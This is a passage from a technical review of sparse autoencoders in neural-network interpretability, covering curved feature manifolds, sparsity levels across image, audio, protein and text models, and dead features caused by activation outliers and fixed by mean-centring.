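Zhou and colleagues also found that the linear depth probe kept almost all of its accuracy when limited to its 64 most important directions, while removing the important directions made the same probe's accuracy fall below 18%. They take this drop as a sign that the depth information is concentrated in those directions. But a fixed probe would fail without the directions it reads even if the model also stored depth elsewhere. Only a new probe trained on the remaining directions could show whether it does. Although depth is one simple quantity, it takes up dozens of directions, some of which are explained by the probe sorting depth into a large number of bins.

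## One concept, one direction

An SAE gives each feature a single direction. Anyone who reads a dictionary as a list of the model's concepts therefore assumes that each concept has a direction of its own. The formal version of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel and colleagues take as the starting point of their DINOv2 study. Every activation x with d numbers equals Dz, where D holds n directions of length 1 and z holds their strengths, under three conditions:

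- There are many more directions than dimensions, so n is much larger than d.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal. No two of them have a dot product larger in size than some small number ε.
- The strengths are sparse. At most k of them differ from zero, and k is much smaller than n.

With more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The DINOv2 dictionary has 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so at least one pair must have a dot product of about 0.036 or more.

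A single direction can represent a yes-or-no concept such as "dog". It can also represent a quantity like the slope of a trend, if the strength along that direction rises with the slope. Some other quantities don't fit a single direction, even in a model that represents them perfectly.

### The phase of a wave

The phase of a sine wave is the point in its cycle where it starts, measured as an angle. Suppose a model stores the phase φ as two numbers, cos φ and sin φ. As φ makes a full turn, the activation moves smoothly once around a circle, but the angle itself climbs to 180° and then jumps to −180°.

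This jump caused trouble in LaBraM, a model of EEG recordings (electrical signals measured on the scalp) trained partly to reconstruct phase angles. In *Advancing Brainwave Modeling with a Codebook-Based Foundation Model*, Barmpas, Panagakis and colleagues (2025) point out that 179° and −179° are only 2° apart on the circle. But the squared difference between the two angles in radians is about 39, close to the largest possible error. The squared differences between their sines and cosines add up to only 2 − 2cos(2°), or about 0.001. Barmpas and colleagues therefore trained their own version to reconstruct the sine and cosine instead.

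The same jump causes errors in a linear probe. If the activation is exactly (cos φ, sin φ) and all phases are equally common, the best linear prediction of φ in radians is 2 sin φ, which explains 6/π² of the variance, or about 61%. For a true phase of 170°, it predicts about 20°. A researcher who saw an r² of 0.61 might conclude that the model represents the phase only roughly, even though the activation determines it exactly.

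A probe can read a cyclic quantity by using two directions instead of one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this with the language model Llama, fitting one linear probe to the sine and another to the cosine. Both are needed because the sine alone gives the rising and falling sides of a cycle the same value, as *From Tables to Time* (2025) notes in its work on forecasting with a model built for tables. For instance, 30° and 150° both have a sine of 0.5. Any other single direction in the plane has the same problem, because the reading w·h still rises and falls once per turn and so takes nearly every value twice. The strength of a single feature therefore can't identify the phase.

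The sine and cosine count as one two-dimensional feature, rather than two concepts with a direction each, under a test from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). A representation with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Phase meets neither condition. The sine and cosine are not independent, because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, so either one fixes the other up to its sign. They also occur together, because both differ from zero at almost every phase.

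The frequency of the same wave doesn't wrap around, so it behaves differently. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, studied transformers that learn from synthetic datasets to make predictions from a handful of examples. When they fed in sine waves with random phases, a linear probe recovered the frequency in all seven networks with an r² of at least 0.95. In six of them, frequency had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with position along the single direction of greatest variation. Training clearly mattered. With random weights, a linear probe on one of the networks reached an r² of only 0.18, although a nonlinear probe still reached 0.99.

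### An SAE on a circle

An SAE has no simple remedy like the pair of probes, because nobody tells it that two directions belong together. A small calculation shows what happens. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and give the SAE n evenly spaced directions. If only one feature can be active per point, the best choice is the nearest direction. For a point at an angle δ from that direction, the strength is cos δ and the squared error is sin² δ. Averaging over all points gives

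mean squared error = ½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)).

| Features | Active per point | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 | 5% |
| 16 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

With one active feature, doubling the dictionary divides the error by roughly four but never removes it. If two features can be active at once, four features pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point exactly. The point at 150°, for example, is 0.5 of "up" plus 0.87 of "left". Because strengths can't be negative, "up" and "left" alone, with an offset of zero, would reach only a quarter of the circle. Three directions 120° apart would also be enough, but four make the arithmetic simpler.

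Sixteen features, with one active at a time, explain 98.7% of the variance, but none represents the phase. Each covers a 22.5° arc, so a person inspecting them would see sixteen separate detectors and might never notice that they form a circle.

An older SAE that penalises the sum of the strengths can use two features at once, but doing so usually doesn't lower its loss. The strengths in the four-feature solution add up to 4/π, or 1.27, on average, compared with 0.99 for sixteen features with one active. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss per point is 0.127 for the four features and 0.112 for the sixteen (0.013 from error and 0.099 from the penalty), so training favours the less accurate solution. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of this type on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly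 as they added features, and the SAEs used dozens of features on the circle before the improvement stopped.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

A circle is the simplest closed *manifold*, a curved set of activations that represents a continuous concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways an SAE can divide up a manifold.

A small, fixed group of features *captures* a manifold if it rebuilds every point on the manifold to within a chosen error and has no more features than the manifold's surrounding space has dimensions. The four features on the circle come close to this. They span the right plane, but the definition allows only two features, and the active pair changes from one quarter of the circle to the next.

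*Tiling* means each feature responds to its own stretch of the manifold, as the eight or sixteen features do. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling with hardly any overlap *shattering*.

*Dilution* is a messier form of tiling in which many redundant features are active at each point, their stretches overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole. An example would be sixteen features on the circle, with five or six active at a time.

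To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and added a few together to make each data point. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on the sums. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per point. The shapes shattered with fewer active features and diluted with more. The right number isn't known for a real model, and different concepts in one layer may need different numbers.

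Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, the SAEs needed many more features than the concept's manifold has dimensions, and even then reconstruction levelled off. They classify this as dilution. For calendar years, some features followed the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

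In all three cases, the features together may reconstruct the activation well and so preserve its geometry, but individual features are harder to interpret. Increasing one tile's strength also pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which could explain some disappointing steering results. Because a circle has no natural starting point, two training runs can tile it differently but equally well.

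Researchers can try to group the features that belong to one manifold afterwards. Engels and colleagues cluster features whose directions are similar. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity of direction recovered their known groups poorly, because features that cover opposite sides of a manifold needn't point the same way. Statistics on which features are active together worked better, because features that jointly capture a manifold are active together, while features that each cover a separate part of it are not. Real SAEs seem to learn diluted features, which do some of both, and this makes the groups hard to separate.

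### Rare concepts with no feature

Tiling a manifold can also take features away from unrelated concepts. Suppose a circle is active on 10% of inputs and an SAE already covers it with eight features. Eight more would cut the error on the circle from 5% to 1.3%, which lowers the average error per input by 0.0037. Using those eight features for eight yes-or-no concepts that each occur once in 10,000 inputs would lower it by at most 0.0008. Training to reduce the error would therefore put all eight on the circle, and the SAE would have no feature for any of the rare concepts.

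Michaud and colleagues turn this into a scaling law. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1 + α), and that the loss on a manifold with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to dictionary size. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to dictionary size raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), so an ever smaller share of new features goes to new concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features had features for just 3 million concepts.

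Nobody has measured α or β for a real network, so whether this happens in practice is unknown. In the same study, when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, which for a circle is the four-feature solution. This is the best argument against it, because real concepts often vary in intensity.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in trained SAEs. Neighbouring tiles should point in almost the same direction, and they found few such neighbours in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 but many in an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1. This difference may not mean that there is more tiling in images, because the SAEs used different penalties, and the one used for InceptionV1 does little to prevent duplicates.

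If a researcher finds no feature for a rare concept, the SAE may have minimised its loss by using its features for other concepts. The model may still represent the rare concept, and the SAE may still be well trained.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 does contain a well-known concept of this kind. Before SAEs came into use, researchers had found a family of neurons in one of its early layers that each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Some orientations had no matching neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and tested their features on synthetic curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to several of the missing orientations.

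One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two ordinary curve features and a weaker feature for the double curve. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew, so the double-curve feature was probably left over from imperfect training.

Gorton's result improves on the neurons, but the circle calculation suggests that there is no correct number of curve detectors to find, because orientation is continuous. A larger dictionary could presumably divide the same range more finely and yield still more "missing" detectors.

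Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity* with a method whose basic unit is a group of directions, called a block. The method keeps the k blocks that contribute most and lets every direction inside them take any strength, positive or negative. In InceptionV1, a single block covered every curve orientation, while each neuron or SAE feature had covered only a limited range.

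The researchers had given the block 16 dimensions, which let them see the shape of the curve. As the orientation makes one full turn, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, and any such loop is a sum of components that go round once, twice, three times and so on. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each needs two dimensions, so the loop spans at least six, and an SAE with four features couldn't rebuild it. The component that goes round twice has the same value for orientations 180° apart, which would explain why some of the original neurons seemed to respond to both.

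In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available. This count is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction, and it can understate how far a curve bends. The curve loop, for example, scores only about 3.4 if each of its components splits its variance evenly between its two dimensions.

The block method also did well on artificial data made by adding known shapes together. Its best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a shape's contribution, compared with 53% for the best-matching feature of a TopK SAE. The comparison somewhat favors the block method, because the test data satisfied that method's assumptions exactly and a single direction can't rebuild a sphere however well the SAE is trained. The InceptionV1 result is more persuasive because the shape came from the network itself.

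### The shape of DINOv2's dictionary

Fel and colleagues asked whether a large vision model as a whole satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. They trained their SAE on activations from 1.4 million photographs and required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which made the dictionary more stable. The SAE used an average of eight features per patch and explained over 88% of the variance.

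Good reconstruction is weak evidence for the hypothesis because it can't distinguish a set of separate directions from a curve covered by many closely spaced features. For example, eight features explain 95% of the variance in a circle, even with only one active at a time. The arrangement of the directions is more informative, and it differs in several ways from what the hypothesis predicts.

- The directions began at random and became more alike during training. Most pairs overlap little, but a noticeable minority point in similar directions.
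- They are unevenly distributed. Some parts of the 768-dimensional space contain many directions and others almost none.
- The 100 features that matter most for a given task, such as estimating depth or finding object boundaries, are more alike than 100 random ones.
- Some pairs point in almost opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as a white shirt and a black shirt.

The opposite pairs are weak evidence against the hypothesis. An SAE can't use negative strengths, so it would naturally represent an axis with two ends as a pair of opposite features. The overlaps are stronger evidence, though the training method may have contributed to them. Weighted averages of real activations tend to resemble one another if the activations are concentrated in part of the space. Tiling would also produce overlaps. If sixteen directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring ones have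 a dot product of 0.92.

Fel and colleagues therefore also examined the activations without an SAE. Within one photograph, the patches' activations lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. If the three main directions of variation are shown as red, green and blue, the colours change gradually across an object and often shift at its edges.

DINOv2 represents neighbouring patches similarly, and this smooth layout reflects something about the content of the picture, not just where each patch is. A linear probe can read a patch's exact location in the early layers, but only a coarse, two-dimensional trace remains by the last layers. When Fel and colleagues removed the components for location, the smooth layout was still there. We wouldn't expect this layout if DINOv2 represented a picture as a list of unrelated on-off concepts.

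### Mixtures of archetypes

To explain this layout, Fel and colleagues propose the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, which replaces directions with *archetypes*. An archetype is a landmark point in activation space, such as the point for a typical rabbit. Archetypes come in groups, for example one for kinds of animal, one for location and one for depth. Each activation is the sum of contributions from a few groups, and each contribution is a weighted average of that group's archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

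The weighted averages of a group's archetypes fill a shape with the archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one such shape to every point of another gives the Minkowski sum of the two shapes, which is where the name comes from.

Under this hypothesis, a weight can't exceed 1, whereas strength along a direction can grow without limit. Steering an activation towards "rabbit" should therefore help only until it reaches the archetype. Steering further should take it away from anything the model normally computes.

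Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer, could produce this structure. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from all the positions, again with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If a head averages (2, 0) and (0, 2) with weights 0.75 and 0.25, its output is (1.5, 0.5), which is on the line segment between them. The layer then adds its heads' outputs, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' shapes.

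This argument doesn't fully support the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, but a head averages vectors from the patches of the current image, so the corners move from one image to the next. DINOv2 also adds the attention output to activations from earlier layers and processes the result further. Fel and colleagues mention that fixed landmarks could come from training, when DINOv2 matches images and patches against two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes.

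They call their evidence preliminary, and it is open to other readings. Straight lines between two patches' activations quickly leave the region where real activations lie, while paths that hop between similar activations stay close to it. The second result is expected, because those paths consist of real activations. The first is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if different patches use different groups, or if real activations fill just part of the shape.

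In another test, about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the patches as accurately as the SAE did, despite tighter constraints on the weights. But the archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The archetypes also formed clusters that tended to be active together, which the hypothesis predicts but many other structures would also produce.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of a single layer can't reveal the groups, because different groups can add up to the same shape. For example, a line segment of length 3 can be the sum of segments of lengths 1 and 2, or of two segments of length 1.5. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such alternatives. For now, their results support the claim that DINOv2's activations have a smooth geometry more strongly than the claim that this geometry consists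 of mixtures of archetypes.

### Curves in language models

Language models have curved representations too, so the continuous light, angles and distances in images don't fully explain them. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, in the right order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations of numbers in six language models of various sizes.

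Models can also represent non-cyclic quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The model represents this count along a curve, but a linear probe still predicts it with an r² of 0.985, which on its own could suggest that the count lies along a single direction.

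The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. The probe works because a curve can twist and still climb steadily in one direction, like a spiral staircase. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, and usually two are active at once. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count, the model's line-breaking changed accordingly.

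Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each of 150 counts, which would be wasteful. They compare the ten features to the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

Supporters of the linear representation hypothesis can accept these findings by loosening it. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sparse sums of nearly orthogonal pieces, each of which may have one or a few dimensions. A circle still counts as "linear" in this version because it lies in a plane. This version is consistent with the evidence from both text and images, but an ordinary SAE doesn't implement it.

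The problem may have been easier to overlook in text. A week has only seven days, so a dictionary of seven features, with one active for each day, can reconstruct all seven points exactly, and people can label the features "Monday" to "Sunday". This looks like a complete success even though the dictionary omits the order of the days. Bhalla and colleagues found features in Llama that favoured particular days. The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so the boundaries between its features are visibly arbitrary.

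## Few features active at once

An SAE can rebuild an activation from a few features only if few concepts matter at that position. This is plausible for text. Most topics, such as tax law or knitting, are irrelevant to any given word, so nearly all of a large set of topic features should be zero. Images, sound and proteins have quantities that are present at every position. An image patch has a brightness, colour, depth and location, a frame of sound has a loudness, and each residue of a folded protein lies somewhere between the buried core and the exposed surface. Text has some of these quantities too, such as a character's place in its line, but in images, sound and proteins they may make up much of what a model has to represent.

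### How the choice of k settles the answer

The number of active features in a trained SAE doesn't show whether a model's concepts are sparse. Suppose a vision model represents each patch as the sum of three vectors, one each for brightness, depth and texture, and each quantity has ten levels. An SAE with 30 features, one for each level, can reconstruct every activation exactly with three active features. An SAE with 1,000 features, one for each combination of levels, can reconstruct the same activations exactly with one. A researcher who sets k = 1, which allows one active feature per patch, gets the second SAE and may conclude that the model has a thousand unrelated concepts.

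The researcher sets the number of active features, k, and can measure how fast the reconstruction error falls as k increases. If every activation were a sum of exactly 100 features, a well-trained SAE's error should fall until k reaches 100 and then stay close to zero.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) gives such a curve for CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with their captions. The paper's TopK SAEs have 4,096 features and reconstruct the single vector that CLIP computes for a whole picture.

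| Active features | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 60 | 13.7% |
| 100 | 9.6% |
| 140 | 6.7% |
| 180 | 4.5% |
| 220 | 3.0% |
| 260 | 2.0% |

Each extra 40 features removes about a third of the remaining error, and the error curve has no bend that would mark a natural number of concepts per picture. Such a number could still exist, because imperfect training would blur the bend, and so would variation in the number from picture to picture.

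Stępień and colleagues suspect that the number does vary, and designed an SAE that chooses k for each input. A small network predicts k from the activation, and is penalized when its average prediction exceeds a set limit. For most of training, a smooth version of the TopK rule lets the reconstruction error adjust the prediction. The SAE used the fewest features for single objects on plain backgrounds, many of them birds, and the most for cluttered scenes and pictures containing writing. Blurring or painting over parts of a complicated picture lowered the predicted k. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it less, perhaps because their sharp edges count as content.

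However, the flexible SAE was hardly any better at reconstruction. It explained 93.5% of the variance with an average of 149 active features, compared with 93.3% for an ordinary TopK SAE with 140. Fixing k seems to add little error here, at least on average. The researchers also can't use the flexible SAE to learn how many concepts a typical picture involves, because they still set the average number of active features through the budget.

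### From 8 active features to more than 1,000

Published settings vary widely. The table compares some of them, including two from *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) for the largest version of ESM-2.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Active per position | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images) | 32,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| Whisper and HuBERT (sound) | 6,144 | 50 | 0.8% |
| PatchTST (time series) | 2,048 | about 190 to 320 | 9% to 16% |
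| ESM-2 (proteins), stronger penalty | 40,000 | 108 | 0.3% |
| ESM-2 (proteins), weaker penalty | 40,000 | 1,281 | 3.2% |
| CLIP (image patches), most layers | 49,152 | about 760 to 1,010 | 1.5% to 2.1% |

DINOv2 and CLIP both process images, but their figures differ by a factor of about 100, so the figures don't support a ranking of modalities.

For sound, Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental noise. They compared three sparsity rules and found BatchTopK slightly better than the others. As usual, allowing more active features lowered the error. Two dictionary sizes gave similar results. They chose an average of 50 active features and a dictionary with eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

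Liu and Xie also chose the number of active features for PatchTST in advance. To compare their structured SAE with four others at similar sparsity, they aimed for 256 active features and accepted settings that gave between 192 and 320. On one dataset of electricity-transformer readings, two of the standard SAEs both had about 250 to 265 active features, but the one with an ordinary sparsity penalty had less than half the error of the TopK version (0.0136 against 0.0305). The error at a given sparsity therefore depends on how the researcher trains the SAE as well as on the model.

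### What sparsity costs in a protein model

Liu and colleagues measured this price in layer 35 of ESM-2's 15-billion-parameter version. Their main measure, "loss recovered", is the familiar score on which zeroing out the layer counts as 0, applied here to the model's error at predicting amino acids. A score of 1 means that the rebuilt activations leave this error unchanged, so 0.66 doesn't mean that the SAE recovered 66% of the activation, or 66% of the model's biological concepts. These are the results for SAEs trained on their largest set of labelled proteins:

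| SAE | Active features | Loss recovered | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 108 | 0.66 | 57% |
| Sparsity penalty | 231 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Sparsity penalty | 444 | 0.87 | 30% |
| Sparsity penalty | 1,281 | 0.99 | 12% |
| TopK | 50 | 0.72 | 46% |
| TopK | 100 | 0.80 | 37% |
| TopK | 500 | 0.93 | 19% |
| TopK | 1,000 | 0.99 | 10% |

The TopK SAE does better with 50 active features than the penalised SAE does with 108, the opposite of the result in PatchTST. So ESM-2 appears to need many active features partly because of the older training method. But even on this lenient scale, the TopK SAE needs hundreds of features to reconstruct the model's activations closely.

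Text looks much sparser by comparison. Stępień and colleagues report that a BatchTopK SAE on the language model Gemma 2 explains 83% of the variance with about 19 active features, while the TopK SAE on the protein model ESM-2 needs 500 to explain 81%. The models, dictionaries and training data all differ, so the factor of 25 is only a rough indication of how much sparser text is. A few features can also explain most of the variance in any model whose activations vary mostly along a few directions, however many concepts the model uses.

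More active features don't necessarily make the labelled concepts easier to find. When Liu and colleagues used the TopK features to predict which biological processes a protein takes part in, going from 50 to 1,000 active features raised the score (area under the curve, at most 1) only from 0.52 to 0.55. Averaged over three kinds of label, the SAE with 1,000 active features scored 0.57 and a linear probe on the original activations scored 0.75, so too small a k was evidently not the SAE's only problem with these concepts.

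### Is CLIP really less sparse than GPT-2?

Joseph and colleagues claim most directly that vision is less sparse than language. SAEs for the small version of GPT-2 typically have 12 to 74 active features per word piece, while their SAEs for CLIP have more than 500 per image patch at a similar explained variance. They also examined another group's SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, and counted 122,631 active features in the vector that summarises a picture. That SAE had still been useful for steering image generation.

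They offer four possible explanations:

- Images may simply contain more information per position than text, and their concepts may lack the steep fall in frequency from common to rare that words show.
- CLIP cuts a picture into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can read 1,024 word pieces at once. Dividing 500 by this factor of 20 gives 25, which is in the normal range for text.
- Patches and summary positions hold different kinds of information, so one level of sparsity may not suit both.
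- Researchers developed the training methods for text, and methods designed for images might give sparser results.

The second explanation makes sense for a whole input. A picture of about 50 patches with 500 active features each has about 25,000 in total, and a passage of 1,024 word pieces with 40 each has about 41,000. By that count, a picture isn't denser than a long passage of text. But someone who wants to understand one patch still has 500 features to read.

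Their tables support the last explanation more than the first, because the high counts come from SAEs trained with almost no sparsity penalty. For SAEs trained only on patches, the weight on that penalty was almost zero at every layer but one. At those layers, roughly 760 to 1,010 features were active and together explained 99% of the variance. At the remaining layer, the penalty was at least 300 times as strong, and 89 active features explained 72% of the variance.

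Counts this high are also not evidence that the activations have a sparse structure. A CLIP activation has 768 numbers, and 768 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any such vector exactly, whether or not the directions correspond to concepts. An SAE that uses about 768 features per activation has not simplified it, even though 98% of the dictionary is inactive.

CLIP has one extra position, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and gradually collects information about the whole picture. Joseph and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on it. At the last layer, the SAE with a sparsity penalty used 386 features to explain 65% of the variance, while the TopK SAE used 64 to explain 84%. The three layers before it show the same pattern. The class token therefore needs far fewer features than the penalised SAE used, and the difference comes entirely from the training method.

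When Joseph and colleagues replaced the class token's last-layer activation with the TopK SAE's reconstruction, CLIP became slightly better at classifying pictures. Its loss fell from 6.762 to 6.758, compared with 6.909 when zeros replaced the activation. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. The improvement is tiny, but it means that the missing 16% of the variance contained little that CLIP needed for this task. Judged by classification loss, 64 features are enough, though a researcher who wants 98% of the variance would conclude that CLIP needs many more.

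### A codec that was not sparse enough

Aparin and colleagues also tried SAEs on EnCodec, a neural audio codec that compresses sound into a code and then reconstructs the sound. They left the results out of their paper because the latent space they obtained was "not sufficiently sparse", and they give no figures.

A codec such as EnCodec is plausibly difficult for SAEs because training rewards it for packing as much of the sound as possible into a small code, where a number that was zero most of the time would waste space. Whisper and HuBERT can discard details that don't help them recognise speech or predict masked frames, while EnCodec needs those details to reconstruct the waveform. If this is right, EnCodec does represent properties of sound, but a sparse dictionary would need many active features to express them. A badly trained SAE could have produced the same outcome, though, and one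 sentence without numbers isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Omitting such cases also makes SAEs look more widely applicable than they are, because the published studies of sound then cover only the models on which the method worked.

### The same SAE on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3

Some differences between modalities have turned out to be a fault in preparing the activations. The clearest case concerns dead features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, compared with 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. (In another of their AlphaFold3 runs the figure was 98%.)

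With the same SAE settings, the share of dead features in the protein model ESM3 ranged from more than 80% in early layers to less than 20% in later ones. Something about the individual layers must cause this difference, so a high share of dead features in some layers doesn't show that SAEs suit text but not proteins.

In the layers with many dead features, a few coordinates of the activation are large and nearly constant at every position. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder row with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets +10 from it on every input, and a row with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other coordinates usually add or subtract only about 1, so the first feature's score is always positive and the second's never is.

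In general, let μ be the average activation and e the encoder row for one feature. The offset b is zero at the start of training, so the feature's score is

e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ).

The first term is a *shift* that is the same for every input, and the second is a *signal* that depends on the input. Simon and colleagues compare their sizes with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. When γ is large, the shift mostly determines whether a feature can become active.

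### Deriving the share of dead features

The share of features that are dead before training starts follows from γ in a few steps.

1. The encoder rows start as random directions of length 1. In a space with d dimensions, the dot product of such a direction with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d.
2. Across features, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. A feature's signal varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
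3. In a test on 100,000 positions, the largest signal that a feature receives is about C = 4.26 of its standard deviations. If the feature's shift is more negative than −C‖σ‖/√d, no input in the test can raise its score above zero.
4. The share of features with a shift this low is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ(a) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a. The number of dimensions cancels out.

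This formula covers features that stay inactive because their score is always negative and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The TopK rule is stricter because a score must also be among the k largest. When γ is large, shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same k features have the largest scores on every input. For k = 64 and a dictionary of n = 8,192 features, the threshold is then about t = 2.42 standard deviations above the average shift, since only 64 in 8,192 shifts exceed that. Replacing zero with this threshold in step 3 gives a dead share of about Φ(t − C/γ).

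| γ | Dead because the score is never positive | Dead under TopK | Features left of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% | about 720 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | about 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| Extremely large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

For example, when γ = 4, C/γ is 1.065, so Φ(−1.065) is 0.14 and Φ(2.42 − 1.065) is 0.91. The TopK column already includes the features in the column before it, so the two shouldn't be added. In the extreme case, half of all features have a negative shift and never get a positive score, and only the 64 with the largest shifts are ever active.

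### A test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set γ. The share of dead features rose steadily with γ and closely followed the predicted curves, although the TopK approximation is accurate only when γ is above about 3.

They then computed γ and the initial share of dead features for 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for deaths under TopK and 0.82 for features with permanently negative scores. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the layers come in the same order on both.) They didn't fit anything to the data.

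Before computing γ, they rescaled the activation at every position to a common size. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3's largest version was −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The rescaling is well justified because multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies all its initial scores equally, so it can't change which k are largest. Size differences between positions inflate the spread without affecting which features are dead.

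Some layers have fewer dead (permanently negative) features than the formula predicts. The shortfall is 5 to 15% in the most visible cases, which are in ESM3 and one version of ESM-2. In several layers of ESM3, the rare extreme signals are much larger than a normal distribution would produce, sometimes eight standard deviations instead of about four. These signals activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

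### Why longer training doesn't solve the problem

The shift would vanish if the learned offset b equaled μ. Training moves b toward μ, but often far too slowly.

The two kinds of dead feature recover differently. Outranked features can become active once the features above them shrink. In the artificial data, this took about 200,000 training steps at γ = 20. Features with permanently negative scores receive no training signal of their own, so they depend on the offset to recover. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, these features stayed dead, while the outranked ones recovered as before.

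After two million steps on artificial data, the offset had moved about 90% of the way to μ at γ = 20, but only 50 to 70% at γ of 30 or more. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had moved less than 0.3% of the way after 100,000 steps. The offset moves slowly because large coordinates amplify changes to the encoder weights that multiply them, but not changes to the offset. The active features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to move the offset.

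Recovery of dead features therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean activation as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% dead features, but AlphaFold3's mean activation is 160 times as long as ESM3's. After equal training, 98% of AlphaFold3's features were still dead, compared with 83% of ESM3's.

The standard remedy for permanently inactive features is an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced for language models. It trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. It helps at moderate γ, mainly by preventing more features from becoming permanently inactive during training. It can't reactivate a feature whose score is always negative, because the ReLU also blocks this loss's gradient.

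### Subtracting the mean

The remedy, *mean-centring*, sets the offset to the mean activation before training, which removes the shift from every score. At the start of training, it reduced dead features from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

This can greatly affect what researchers find. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from the annotations in a protein database and counted how many had at least one closely matching feature in the middle layer of ESM3.

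| Features in dictionary | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centring the smallest dictionary added 39 concepts, while making the dictionary four times as large without centring added only 12. The model and its activations were the same in both columns, so a researcher with the largest uncentred SAE could have overestimated the number of concepts ESM3 lacks by 54.

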